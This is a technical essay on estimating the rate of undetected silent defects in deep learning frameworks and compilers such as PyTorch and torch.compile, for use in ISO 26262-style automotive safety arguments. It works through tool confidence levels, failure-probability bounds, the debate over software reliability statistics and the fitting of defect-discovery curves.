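# Estimating the rate of undetected silent defects in deep learning tools for safety arguments

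## Silent defects in deep learning tools and why a safety argument must address them

A silent defect is a software fault that produces a wrong result without a crash, an exception or a warning. Deep learning tools, meaning any software that trains, converts, compiles or runs a neural network, contain such defects, as all large programs do. A network trained or run with a faulty tool still gives answers, often decent ones, so its developers have little reason to suspect the tool. Makers of cars and medical devices have to argue in writing that their products are safe. When a product contains a neural network, that argument depends on the correctness of every tool used to build or run the network. The manufacturer must either state how likely it is that a silent defect damaged the network or show that its own checks would have caught the damage.

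### From Python code to the chip

A developer typically writes a fairly short Python program that lists the layers of a network and sets up its training. A framework such as PyTorch, which began at Facebook, or Google's TensorFlow supplies nearly everything underneath. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) divides a framework into five levels. The top level is the interface that the developer calls. The graph level below it turns the model into a network of operations and rearranges them for speed. The third level contains the operations themselves, such as convolutions and logarithms. The fourth contains general utilities like type conversion, and the fifth adapts the framework to a particular operating system or chip, for instance by allocating memory on a GPU. In 2021, Chen and colleagues counted about 3.1 million lines of code in TensorFlow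 and about 1.8 million in PyTorch.

Many projects now also use a compiler. PyTorch's is torch.compile, and *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. TorchDynamo reads the Python program as it runs and records the operations as a graph. TorchInductor merges and rewrites those operations, then generates source code in Triton for GPUs or C++ for ordinary processors. A further compiler (Triton's own, or GCC or Clang) turns that code into machine instructions. For the most demanding arithmetic, frameworks often call a library from the chip maker, such as Nvidia's cuDNN, which is closed source. The calculation therefore passes through several translations before it reaches the chip, and each is supposed to preserve its meaning.

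A defect anywhere in this stack can do harm at two points in a model's life. The first is training, where it leaves a wrong model on disk. Simon (2025) describes such a case in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*. A small network stopped improving too early, and Simon spent days adjusting settings and rewriting code, assuming the mistake was Simon's own. Half of the network's weights still had exactly their starting values, because two operations in PyTorch's code for Apple GPUs computed the update and then wrote it to a temporary buffer instead of to the weights. This happened only when the weights had an unusual layout in memory. PyTorch 2.4 fixed those two operations, but upgrading a tool does not repair models it has already trained, so the affected models have to be trained again.

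Silent defects can also arise in deployment, when the stored model is correct but the machine computes it wrongly. InfoQ (2025) reported that a latent bug in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips, affected requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks in 2025. The bug corrupted the step that selects the most likely next words. Two other infrastructure problems overlapped with it, and users' complaints were so mixed that Anthropic could not identify a single cause from them. Because the weights were never wrong, repairing the compiler prevents further errors of this kind, but it does not undo the outputs already produced, which would matter most in a vehicle.

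### Fault, failure and oracle

People who write about these problems use "bug", "error" and "malfunction" almost interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish a defect from its effects. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch do this with three terms from the general theory of dependable systems. A tool fault is a defect in the tool's code or design, a tool error is an unexpected internal state while the tool runs, and a tool failure is an unexpected output. A fault can remain in the code for years without causing an error because nobody gives the tool the input that activates it.

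In one of the bugs that Li and colleagues collected, torch.compile silently changes a program's output. The program holds the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and a counter. Each call moves the counter on by one and returns the number at that position, so six calls should return the whole list in order. Compiled with torch.compile, the program returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, and no message appeared at any stage. To save time, torch.compile reuses a graph it has already compiled when certain conditions, called guards, still hold. The fault is that the guards failed to track the counter, the error is the outdated graph that torch.compile reused as a result, and the failure is the 5 returned in place of a 6.

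To notice the failure, a tester needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether an output is wrong. A good one is available here, because the tester can run the same program without the compiler and compare the outputs. But a tester who made only four calls would have seen four correct numbers and passed the compiler.

The oracle is less exact for real networks. A compiler may add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently, so correct compiled code can differ from the original in the last digits. The tester has to choose a tolerance, and will miss a defect that shifts the output by less than that. Training is even harder to check, because nobody knows the right weights beforehand. Simon used a makeshift rule that the weights should change if the gradients are not zero, and applied it only after the loss curve looked suspicious.

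### The first count: Keras and TensorFlow

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) published the first study devoted to such defects, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*. From TensorFlow's public issue tracker, they collected all 1,168 closed reports that were labelled "bug" and concerned Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. Three of them independently read every report and voted on whether it described a real, reproducible bug that was eventually fixed and never stopped the program. All three voted yes on 57 reports and no on 1,032. After they discussed the rest and removed duplicates and user mistakes, 77 silent bugs remained.

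They sorted the 77 bugs into seven scenarios by their effect on the user's program, and graded each bug on a four-level impact scale. Level 1 bugs affect only what appears on the screen. Level 2 bugs give the user false information about the model, though the model itself works as it should. Level 3 bugs disturb the model's inner workings, speed or settings, with little or no change in output. Level 4 bugs materially change the model's results.

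| Scenario | Share of the 77 bugs | An example and its impact level |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | Average loss comes out wrong when the last batch of data is smaller than the rest (2) |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | The user sets the learning rate to zero and the weights keep changing (3) |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | A progress bar floods the screen with "=" signs (1) |
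| Wrong save/reload | 13.0% | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after saving and reloading the model (4) |
| Wrong resulting shape | 7.8% | Keras reports the wrong output dimensions for a custom layer (2) |
| Performance degradation | 5.2% | Repeated evaluation takes ever more memory and runs far slower than in the previous major version (3) |
| Wrong resulting structure | 3.9% | Wrapping one model inside another creates duplicate layers (2) |

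The top level matters most for safety. Thirteen of the wrong calculations and six of the save-and-reload bugs reached it. The figure of 77 overstates the number of defects that would concern a safety engineer, because it includes harmless ones such as the progress bar bug, which meets the study's definition of silent.

In another way, the count understates silent defects. The 77 bugs are 6.6% of 1,168 reported issues, which is not the rate of silent defects in the tools. A defect that nobody noticed, or that somebody noticed but blamed on their own code, produced no report, and Tambon and colleagues excluded open reports because those had no confirmed fix. Their survey of 103 developers gives some idea of how much the reports miss. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 55% of respondents said they had met such a bug. One added, about wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed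 it if the model converges anyway". The scenarios that respondents had met most often were, if anything, the rarer ones in the tracker, but with only seven scenarios to compare, that correlation is weak evidence. The causes are unclear too, because only 29 of the 77 bugs had an identifiable code change that fixed them, and many of the others went away in a later version.

The study established that silent defects get past a major framework's own tests into released versions, and that some of them ruin a model. But its bugs come from an older version of Keras and predate torch.compile. Li and colleagues later found 116 confirmed and fixed correctness bugs in that compiler alone, from reports filed over the two years up to April 2025. Later sections discuss what one can infer from these newer counts.

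### How a safety standard grades a tool

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a product meets its safety requirements. The evidence might be test results, design reviews or analyses of what happens when a part breaks. The main claim, as ISO, the international standards body, words it, is the absence of unreasonable risk rather than of all risk. Much of the evidence holds only if the tools used to build and test the product worked correctly. For example, a simulated crash test is weak evidence if the simulator had a fault, and so is a neural network's accuracy figure if the compiler gave the vehicle a slightly different network from the one measured.

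ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has an unusually explicit procedure for this in Part 8, clause 11. The 2018 edition is current, and the consultancy Omnex (2026) expects its successor in the second quarter of 2028. ISO has also published a specification for AI in vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It tailors and extends ISO 26262 and has its own clause on confidence in AI development frameworks. According to *ISO/PAS 8800*, a web page by Validas, which sells tool qualification, the principles of clause 11 apply there directly. Clause 11 is therefore the place to start.

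Tool classification begins with tool impact. Wildmoser and colleagues ask whether a failure of the tool can put a safety-related fault into the product, and whether it can cause somebody to miss a fault that is already there. If neither is possible, the tool is graded TI1. Otherwise it is graded TI2. A framework that trains a safety-related network is TI2 because its failure can introduce a fault, and a test program that only checks the network is TI2 because its failure can leave a fault undetected.

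Tool error detection (TD) grades the confidence that measures in the tool or elsewhere in the development process will prevent or detect the tool's wrong outputs. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 low. The TI and TD grades together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. For a TI2 tool, TD1 leads to TCL1, TD2 to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3. The name is misleading because a higher level means that the tool needs more scrutiny, not that it is more trustworthy.

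A tool at TCL2 or TCL3 needs qualification, which means evidence about the tool itself. The standard offers four methods:

- increased confidence from use, an argument from the tool's track record, subject to conditions
- evaluation of the process by which the vendor developed the tool
- validation of the tool, mainly by testing it against its requirements
- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard

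How strongly each of the four methods is recommended depends on the product's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. In the TCL3 table that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reproduces in its training slides, confidence from use and evaluation of the development process are more strongly recommended at ASIL A and B, while validation and development under a safety standard are more strongly recommended at C and D. According to a footnote, no safety standard fully fits the development of software tools, so a vendor has to select the relevant parts of one. None of the four methods naturally produces a defect rate, although a record of use comes closest.

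A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification at any ASIL. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, written by a working group of automotive suppliers and chip makers, gives the example of a program that generates C code from a design model. The generator is TCL3 if nobody checks its output. It is TCL1 if engineers fully verify the generated code by tests, reviews and static analysis, run a dedicated checking program over it, or compare it with code from a different generator. As Siemens notes in an article, the level applies to a tool in a particular use, not to the tool alone.

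On a real project the effect can be large. In *ISO 26262*, a paper on tool chain analysis, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues examined 37 tools that an automotive software team used for 136 separate purposes. Under the team's existing process, 11 of the tools needed qualification. The team then added further checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort, such as having someone read through the log of compiler calls. Ten of the 11 tools dropped to TCL1, but the tools themselves had not changed, so any faults they contained were still there. Most of the researchers worked for Validas, which makes the analysis software they used and so had an interest in a good result. Safety standards also differ on whether such checks can remove the need for qualification. According to the paper, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, classifies each tool in isolation and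 always requires qualification for tools in its top class.

An engineer who can defend TD1 doesn't need to know how many silent defects a framework contains, so many practitioners see counting them as a waste of effort. The counterargument is that "high confidence" of detection is itself a claim about probability, only without a number, and that the code generator example makes TD1 look easier to defend than it is for deep learning. Engineers can read generated C code and test it against the design it came from, but a trained network has no such design. The save-and-reload bug is easy to detect by measuring accuracy before saving and after reloading. But if a defect like Simon's froze part of a larger network and the rest learned to compensate, the model might reach an accuracy that looks ordinary, and it is hard to name a routine check that would catch the defect with high confidence. Without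 such a check, the framework stays at TCL2 or TCL3, and someone has to produce evidence about the tool.

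## Stating the claim as a probability

Nobody can check the claim that a framework is trustworthy, because it doesn't specify what evidence would count against it. A checkable claim would put an upper bound on the probability that a silent defect harms a released model and the project's own checks miss the harm. To state that bound, an engineer first has to decide what to count.

### Per call, per run or per release

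A failure rate needs an exposure unit, which is the quantity you divide the number of failures by. Suppose a company has trained 50 models and put five of them into vehicles. Each training run made 100 million calls to operators, which are single steps of the calculation, such as a convolution. The company's engineers later discover that a silent defect ruined one of the 50 models, which was also one of the five in vehicles.

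| Exposure unit | Number of units | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator call | 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| Training run | 50 | 2% |
| Model release | 5 | 20% |

All three rates describe the same event, but the first, which a supplier would prefer to quote, is the least sound. Training repeatedly sends arrays of the same shapes through the same operators, so a defect tends to occur at nearly every step or at none. Simon's defect affected the same weights at each update, so counting by call would give thousands of failures, while counting by run gives one. Calls can also depend on earlier calls, as in the torch.compile bug that returned four correct numbers before the first wrong one.

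Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, discuss a similar difficulty with operating systems. A company that wants to use one in a safety-critical product may have logs of 100 million hours without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the only plausible trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and that everything the system receives during the run is a single input, which will almost never occur again. A training run fits this description well, because the data, their order, the settings and the random starting weights together form one input, and the run produces one model.

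Some products need different units for different kinds of failure. *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems*, a 2011 draft for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Its failure to act when needed is measured as a probability per demand, and needless shutdowns as a frequency per year. A compiler defect that affects a car only in certain traffic scenes could likewise be measured as a rate per hour of driving. For a claim about tools, though, the most useful unit is the model release (one trained model and its compiled build), because the manufacturer has to argue that each release is safe and a corrupted release reaches every vehicle that installs it.

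### Four factors and a running example

Consider a pedestrian detector that a carmaker trains in PyTorch and compiles for the computer in a vehicle. A silent defect harms a release only if several things happen in turn. The project must trigger the defect at least once during training or the build, and the chance of that is the trigger probability, q. The defect must then change the detector's behaviour enough to matter for safety (corruption probability, c), and the project's checks must fail to reveal the change (miss probability, m). If N is the number of silent defects still present in the tools, then:

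P(uncaught harmful corruption in a release) ≤ Σ qᵢ × cᵢ × mᵢ, summed over all N defects

This is a simple calculation and does not come from a standard. The sum is an upper limit because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events are related. With average values, the right-hand side becomes N × q × c × m.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Meaning for the detector | Evidence that bears on it |
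|---|---|---|---|
| N | 200 | Silent defects left in the tool versions used | Curves fitted to past bug reports; fuzzing, which tests a tool with masses of generated programs; the overlap between different fuzzers' finds |
| q | 0.01 | One release in 100 triggers a given defect | Records of how people use the tool, which bear on N and q together |
| c | 0.1 | One triggered defect in ten matters for safety | Fault injection, in which researchers plant defects on purpose |
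| m | 0.1 | The checks miss one harmful corruption in ten | Comparison with a second framework; independent checks of the finished model |

With these values, a release triggers two of the 200 defects on average. Those two cause 0.2 harmful corruptions, of which 0.02 get past the checks. At most one release in 50 therefore carries an uncaught harmful corruption.

All four values are invented to illustrate the calculation. The available evidence suggests only that 200 isn't an absurd value for N. Li and colleagues collected 116 torch.compile bugs, and their testing technique, AlignGuard, found 23 more that PyTorch's developers confirmed. Neither count measures N, which is the number of defects still there.

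Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one makes the result wrong by a factor of ten. If N is really 2,000, the bound rises to 0.2. The carmaker could bring it back to 0.02 by improving its checks until m is 0.01. It has far more control over its checks than over the number of defects in PyTorch, which is a fair argument for spending the effort on m, although somebody still has to show that m is 0.01.

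### Why the averages can mislead

Multiplying averages gives the right sum only if the factors are unrelated, and they probably are related. Users run into frequently triggered defects early. If they notice the damage, they report it and the developers fix the fault, so the defects that remain are mostly rare or hard to see. The triggers that Li and colleagues describe are consistent with this: non-default parameters, extreme numerical values, or a change made in place to an array that shares its memory with another. These descriptions don't measure q, since a trigger that looks odd in a bug report may be routine in somebody's project. Still, an engineer who estimates q and m from known bugs will probably set q too high and m too low for the defects that remain.

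The remaining defects also differ from one another. A defect that many projects trigger can survive for years only if people rarely notice it, so among the survivors a high q may go with a high m. Suppose half of the 200 defects have q = 0.018 and m = 0.18, and the other half have q = 0.002 and m = 0.02. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.1, but the sum is now about 0.033. If the two values of m were swapped, so that the often-triggered defects were easier to catch, the averages would stay the same but the sum would be about 0.007, less than a quarter as large.

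Severity matters too, because severe damage is easy to catch. Li and colleagues mention a torch.compile bug that stopped the large language model OLMo from converging in training. For a defect like that, c is close to 1, but m is close to 0, because nobody releases a model that failed to learn. More of the sum is likely to come from moderate damage, such as a pedestrian detector that performs somewhat worse at dusk.

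### The dispute over software failure probabilities

Many engineers would find it odd to say that software fails with some probability. Software does not wear out as mechanical parts do, and a deterministic program produces the same result every time it starts from the same input and internal state.

The objection is decades old. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) reports that some software engineers held that software does not fail at all, because nothing in it physically changes, and others that its reliability is either zero or one. The council's committee nevertheless wanted software failures included in the risk calculations for nuclear plants, since leaving them out amounts to assuming that they never happen. It also concluded that the probabilities of software failure are not substantially different from those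 of many other rare events, though one member, Nancy Leveson, did not concur with that conclusion. An expert panel later commissioned by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also accepted failure probabilities for software, but the regulator acknowledged in a 2011 draft that there was no consensus on how to calculate them.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue against stating the claim as a probability in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Many reliability models assume that each execution of a program fails independently and with the same probability, which Daniels and Tudor call an "unwarranted assumption" in most cases. They give the example of a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th execution. Its testers gain great confidence from 65,535 successful executions, but the next one is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on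 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

Daniels and Tudor add that a reliability figure holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same pattern of use, and only if somebody reliably records the faults. Under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, engineers cannot infer a failure rate from how rigorously they developed a program. Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company makes a tool for this.

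Their opponents place the randomness in the inputs the program receives. In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin (2015) models this as drawing balls from an urn. Each ball represents one execution and is labelled with its input. The ball is white if the output was right and black if it was wrong, and its colour never changes because the program is deterministic. The randomness comes from which ball is drawn. If one ball in 100 is black, the failure probability is 0.01. Common inputs appear on more balls, so the urn reflects the operational profile, which is how often each kind of use occurs. Ladkin's argument requires that the program always starts from the same state and that every output is judged correctly.

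The two sides agree on more than their papers suggest. In the mailing-list exchange *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor wrote that the environment is random rather than the software, and Littlewood (2015) replied "Exactly".

The remaining dispute is mostly about whether engineers can meet the conditions. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, objects that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. If the counter keeps its value between executions, the executions are not independent and the coin model does not apply. If the program starts afresh each time, this problem disappears. The date is an input, and tests on past dates alone support no conclusion about future ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the date example a textbook mistake. They cite Sizewell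 B, a British nuclear reactor whose main protection software was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Statistical testing, which uses a long series of successes to bound the failure rate, eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this limit. They concede that nobody can demonstrate in advance the far stricter limits required for some aircraft systems, around one failure in a billion.

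The reply seems right in principle, but Sizewell B is a favourable case. Demands on a reactor protection system are rare, and engineers understand them well. By contrast, people use a deep learning framework in many different ways, its developers release new versions often, and there is usually no exact rule for judging a trained model. A carmaker would have the most trouble meeting the conditions that Daniels and Tudor list.

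### A training run repeated with nothing changed

If the carmaker trains the pedestrian detector 100 times with the same code, data, random seeds, tool versions and hardware, and gets identical weights every time, those runs do not count as 100 successes. In Ladkin's terms, the team has drawn the same ball 100 times. It has also not checked the ball's colour, because agreement between runs does not show that any of them was right. This test could miss Simon's defect, since the same half of the network could be frozen in every copy.

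Daniels and Tudor have a point here. The chance that the next repeat is corrupted is either zero or one, and the 100 repeats provide no evidence about any other configuration. This is slightly less clear-cut if the hardware adds numbers in a varying order, because the weights then differ slightly between repeats. Ladkin allows for such steps by treating the result as a distribution, but warns that the number of possibilities grows quickly. Even then, a defect that depends only on an array's layout in memory would occur every time.

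A trigger probability q of 0.01 can be read as a frequency over many releases, with about one release in 100 triggering the defect. Each release has new training data and perhaps a wider layer or a newer PyTorch, so it is a new draw from the possible configurations. For one frozen configuration, q describes only the engineers' uncertainty about whether it triggers the defect. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) makes this distinction between uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in people's beliefs about it.

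It is also hard to be sure that nothing has changed. Ladkin recounts an experiment in the North Sea in which a team jammed GPS signals and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer told the team that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component inside it did. The memory layout in Simon's case was a similar hidden input. Two configurations that look alike in the developer's code may differ in a way that triggers a defect.

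### How sure the engineers are

A bound of 0.02 is of little use if the people who calculated it doubt their inputs, so Bishop and colleagues attach a confidence to each claim. Suppose the carmaker's engineers are 90% confident that the risk of corruption per release is at most 0.02. The most pessimistic assumption is that corruption is certain if they are wrong. The probability of corruption is then at most x + y − xy, where x is the doubt and y is the claimed bound. Here that is 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.118, most of which comes from the doubt. Halving the bound to 0.01 would lower the total only to 0.109, whereas raising the confidence to 99% would lower it to about 0.03.

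Bishop and colleagues consider this bound too pessimistic to be useful by itself, but it improves quickly as the system runs without failing. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. The worst-case probability of failure starts at 0.0105 and falls to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. The calculation assumes that the demands are representative of real use and that the oracle is perfect. If each release counts as one demand, a carmaker with four releases a year would need more than 12 years to reach 50 and would use many versions of PyTorch in that time. It would also have to know that none of the 50 releases was silently corrupted.

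## Fitting a discovery curve to reported defects

N looks like the easiest of the bound's four factors to estimate, because developers keep dated records of the defects people have already found. If people keep searching and find fewer new defects each year, presumably fewer are left. A reliability growth model expresses that reasoning as a curve, which an engineer fits to past discoveries and extends to predict how many defects remain or how often the software will fail. Yim's *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) notes that more than a hundred such models exist.

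Nobody seems to have published a discovery curve fitted to the silent defects of a deep learning framework. The existing studies classify defects. Chen and colleagues, for instance, sorted 1,000 framework bugs by cause and symptom, which doesn't produce a curve over time. The carmaker with the pedestrian detector would have to fit one itself.

### Which defects, and which clock

The carmaker first needs a rule for which reports to count. PyTorch's issue tracker has a suitable label, "module: correctness (silent)", and *PyTorch Backlog Intelligence*, an online digest of the tracker, lists open issues that carry it. But counting by label misses any silent defect that nobody labelled. In *Software issues report for bug fixing process*, Ajibode, Dong and Yang (2023) found that a significant portion of 16,921 issues from six machine learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, had no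 proper category.

The number of reports can also differ from the number of defects. Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Jax* (2026) covers a week in April in which people opened 12 issues about JAX, a framework from Google. Eight of them concerned inconsistent numerical results. In one, the output of a compiled model differed from that of the uncompiled model by about 48%, which is hard to attribute to rounding. But someone replied to another report that some numerical difference is normal, and questioned whether it was useful to open several issues with only a script attached. The eight reports could come from eight defects or from one, and some may not involve a defect.

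Since N refers to the tool version in use, the carmaker should merge duplicate reports and keep only confirmed defects that were present in its version of PyTorch. Confirmation takes time, so the latest year's count will be too low at first, which alone can make the curve appear to flatten.

The choice of time axis matters just as much. Calendar time is easy to obtain, but the number of defects found depends on how much the software is used and tested. Suppose the yearly counts fall from 60 to 36 to 22 while the developers' testing falls from 10,000 hours to 6,000 to 3,700. The cumulative curve flattens when plotted against calendar time, but against testing hours it is a straight line at about six defects per thousand hours, with no sign that undiscovered defects are running out. The number of training runs would be a better axis still, because the carmaker wants a risk per run or per release,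 but nobody records every PyTorch user's runs.

### A fit to three years of reports

Jelinski and Moranda's model assumes that a program starts with K defects and that people find each remaining one at the same rate, φ. After i − 1 fixes, the rate of new discoveries is:

φ × (K − (i − 1))

Each fix therefore lowers the rate by the same amount. According to Yim, the model also assumes that failures are independent and equally severe, that the software runs in tests as it does in production, and that developers correct each fault immediately without adding another.

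Goel and Okumoto's model is a smooth relative of this one. The expected number of defects found by time t is:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the total number of defects that people will eventually find, and b is the rate at which they find each one. The number still undiscovered is a × e^(−bt). Actual counts scatter randomly around the curve, which makes the model convenient for yearly totals.

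Suppose, as an invented example, that users and developers reported 60, 36 and 22 silent defects in three successive years. Each count is about 0.6 times the one before, as it would be if people found 40% of the remaining defects every year. If 60 was 40% of the original total, that total was 150. People have found 118, so about 32 are left. In the formula, a is 150 and b is about 0.51 per year. With the same values, the Jelinski-Moranda model predicts that people will find a new defect about every 5 days at the start and about every 22 days once 32 remain.

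The estimate of 32 remaining defects is very imprecise. Even if the Goel-Okumoto model is exactly right, a standard likelihood calculation on these three counts gives a 95% range of roughly 14 to 94. The estimate is particularly sensitive to the last count. If late confirmations raised that count from 22 to 28, the best-fit estimate would rise to about 54.

The next step is to check the curve on data that played no part in the fit. The carmaker could fit it to the first two years alone, which gives a prediction of about 22 for the third, and the count was indeed 22. It could then wait for the fourth year, for which the prediction is 13. A count of 40 would refute the model. A count near 13 would be reassuring, but it would not settle how many defects remain, because very different assumptions lead to almost the same yearly counts:

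| Model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (forecast) | Undiscovered after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 | 32 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 60 | 34 | 24 | 18 | No finite number |
| Two groups of defects | 60 | 36 | 22 | 14 | About 260 |

The Musa-Okumoto model, also standard, uses a logarithmic curve that rises slowly without limit. With these counts, it reaches about 200 discoveries by year ten, while the Goel-Okumoto curve never passes 150. The model in the bottom row assumes 138 fairly easy defects, of which people find about 42% a year, and 240 hard ones, of which they find 1% a year. Its forecast for year four differs from Goel-Okumoto's by one defect, but its estimate of the number still undiscovered is eight times as large.

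The two-group assumption is closer than equal rates to what is known about real software. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) cites an analysis of seven IBM and Stratus products in which the logarithms of the failure rates roughly followed a bell curve. Within a product, the failure rates of the middle two-thirds of defects differed by a factor of at least 170. With a spread that wide, early counts include very few of the hard-to-find defects.

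### How a framework breaks the assumptions

A framework also changes while people are searching it. Yim points out that growth models suit software whose total number of defects is fixed when testing begins. Developers who release new code every week add defects as well as removing them. Suppose new PyTorch code adds 30 silent defects a year, while people keep finding each one at the same rate. The number remaining then climbs from 32 towards about 59, even though the fitted curve falls towards zero. The rate at which the code changes may also be changing. In its playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) lets contributors have a coding agent fix code review comments autonomously.

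The carmaker can avoid part of this problem by staying on one version and counting only defects that were already in it. But that version doesn't receive the fixes made in later ones, so the 118 known defects remain, and the team has to check whether its project triggers any of them. The curve covers only the unknown defects, and fewer people are left to find those as other users move to newer versions.

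Simple curves can fit badly when software keeps changing, as Yim's own data show. The data cover seven years of outages in machine learning services with billions of users. Monthly outages rose in some periods, fell in others and sometimes stayed level, and one-parameter models didn't estimate them accurately. Yim had more success with time series methods, the best of which forecast a year of outages from one type of cause with errors below 6%. But such forecasts extrapolate from past reports and don't estimate how many defects remain unreported. Outages are also a poor stand-in for silent defects, because they are conspicuous and often have operational causes.

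Fixes can add faults too. A variant of the Jelinski-Moranda model, also by Goel and Okumoto, allows for this by replacing the discovery rate with:

λ × (K − p(i − 1))

λ is the discovery rate per defect, like φ above. Yim calls p the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula only makes sense if p is the probability that a fix works, because the formula becomes the original model when p = 1. If nine fixes in ten work, the 118 fixes in the example remove about 106 defects and leave 44 instead of 32.

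It's currently hard to know what value of p to use. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes outages in November at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) found no published figure for how often developers have to revert AI-generated security fixes, and asked its readers whether anybody had one. Security patches aren't fixes to numerical code, but there seems to be no better evidence for frameworks.

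The most damaging assumption for an estimate of silent defects is that every failure leads to a report. The total a in the Goel-Okumoto formula is the number of defects that people will eventually report. If PyTorch also contained 500 silent defects whose effects no user would ever recognise, the yearly counts would still be 60, 36 and 22, and the fit would still give 32 remaining defects. More years of data wouldn't help, because those 500 defects would never be reported. The gap between reported and actual defects may be tolerable for a word processor, but it could be large for defects like Simon's.

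### What a new detection method does to the curve

A curve can also flatten because a search method has run out of defects that it can find. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) gives an example from software that lies beneath PyTorch, namely LLVM (the basis of Clang and of AMD's GPU compiler) and ptxas (Nvidia's low-level GPU compiler).

In January 2026, Lebar and an AI coding tool wrote a fuzzer for part of LLVM. It generated random programs and checked that each behaved the same after compilation. Lebar found and fixed five bugs over a few weeks, then lost interest as new ones took longer to appear. In May, Lebar fuzzed ptxas, with newer AI models writing and adjusting the fuzzer. This found 40 miscompiled programs in three days, and the count had reached about 80 a week later, though some probably shared a cause. A fuzzer for LLVM's AMD code found bugs at a similar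 rate.

Then both fuzzers slowed until they needed hours to find anything new. A growth model fitted at that point would have put the number of remaining defects close to zero. Lebar then asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read the AMD part of LLVM with 50 agents at a time. The agents reported a bug every four minutes. On the code for ordinary x86 processors, they reported almost two a minute, and the rate showed no sign of falling when Lebar stopped them after spending more than $10,000.

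These rates count suspected bugs, so they don't translate directly into N. Every bug from the fuzzer was a demonstrated miscompilation, whereas the agents relied on judgement and were sometimes wrong. The bugs the agents found were less severe on average, and Lebar had examined only about a fifth of the x86 ones. But one of the 30 or so Lebar examined was an alarming bug in which LLVM could split a single indivisible write to memory into two separate writes. This would usually be harmless but would occasionally corrupt data without raising an error. Lebar thought a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding it.

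The batches published in 2026 for the frameworks themselves are smaller. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes PHOENIX, a system that searches PyTorch for bugs without running it. Language models first summarise what went wrong in 40 past PyTorch bugs and 16 general types of security weakness. They then trace how an array's properties, such as its shape, data type and memory layout, pass from the Python code to the C++ and GPU code, and look for places where the lower layer relies on something that the upper layer doesn't guarantee. In one such bug, the documentation limits the number of dimensions an input can have, but the C++ code doesn't check this limit.

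PHOENIX found 31 new bugs in PyTorch. Maintainers confirmed 26 and accepted patches for 20. The fuzzers that Yang and colleagues ran for comparison had missed 30 of the 31, so a curve fitted to those fuzzers' finds would have given almost no indication of them. Not all of these bugs are silent, since PHOENIX also looks for faults that cause crashes or invalid memory access. TransFuzz, from *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), specifically targeted silent bugs and found 31 in PyTorch, somewhat more than Li and colleagues found with AlignGuard. No one seems to have reported a batch of hundreds of confirmed silent defects in PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow yet.

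Other projects have received much larger batches. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains the software analysis program radare2, describes receiving 372 AI-written reports in a single email and finding no false positives. The code had been fuzzed for years, and pancake had already fixed everything that an earlier AI system found that year. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) shows the curve of reported bugs in QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, bending upwards around March 2026. The causes are mixed, as some reports are worthless and nearly half of the open confidential ones concern parts of the code that few people maintain.

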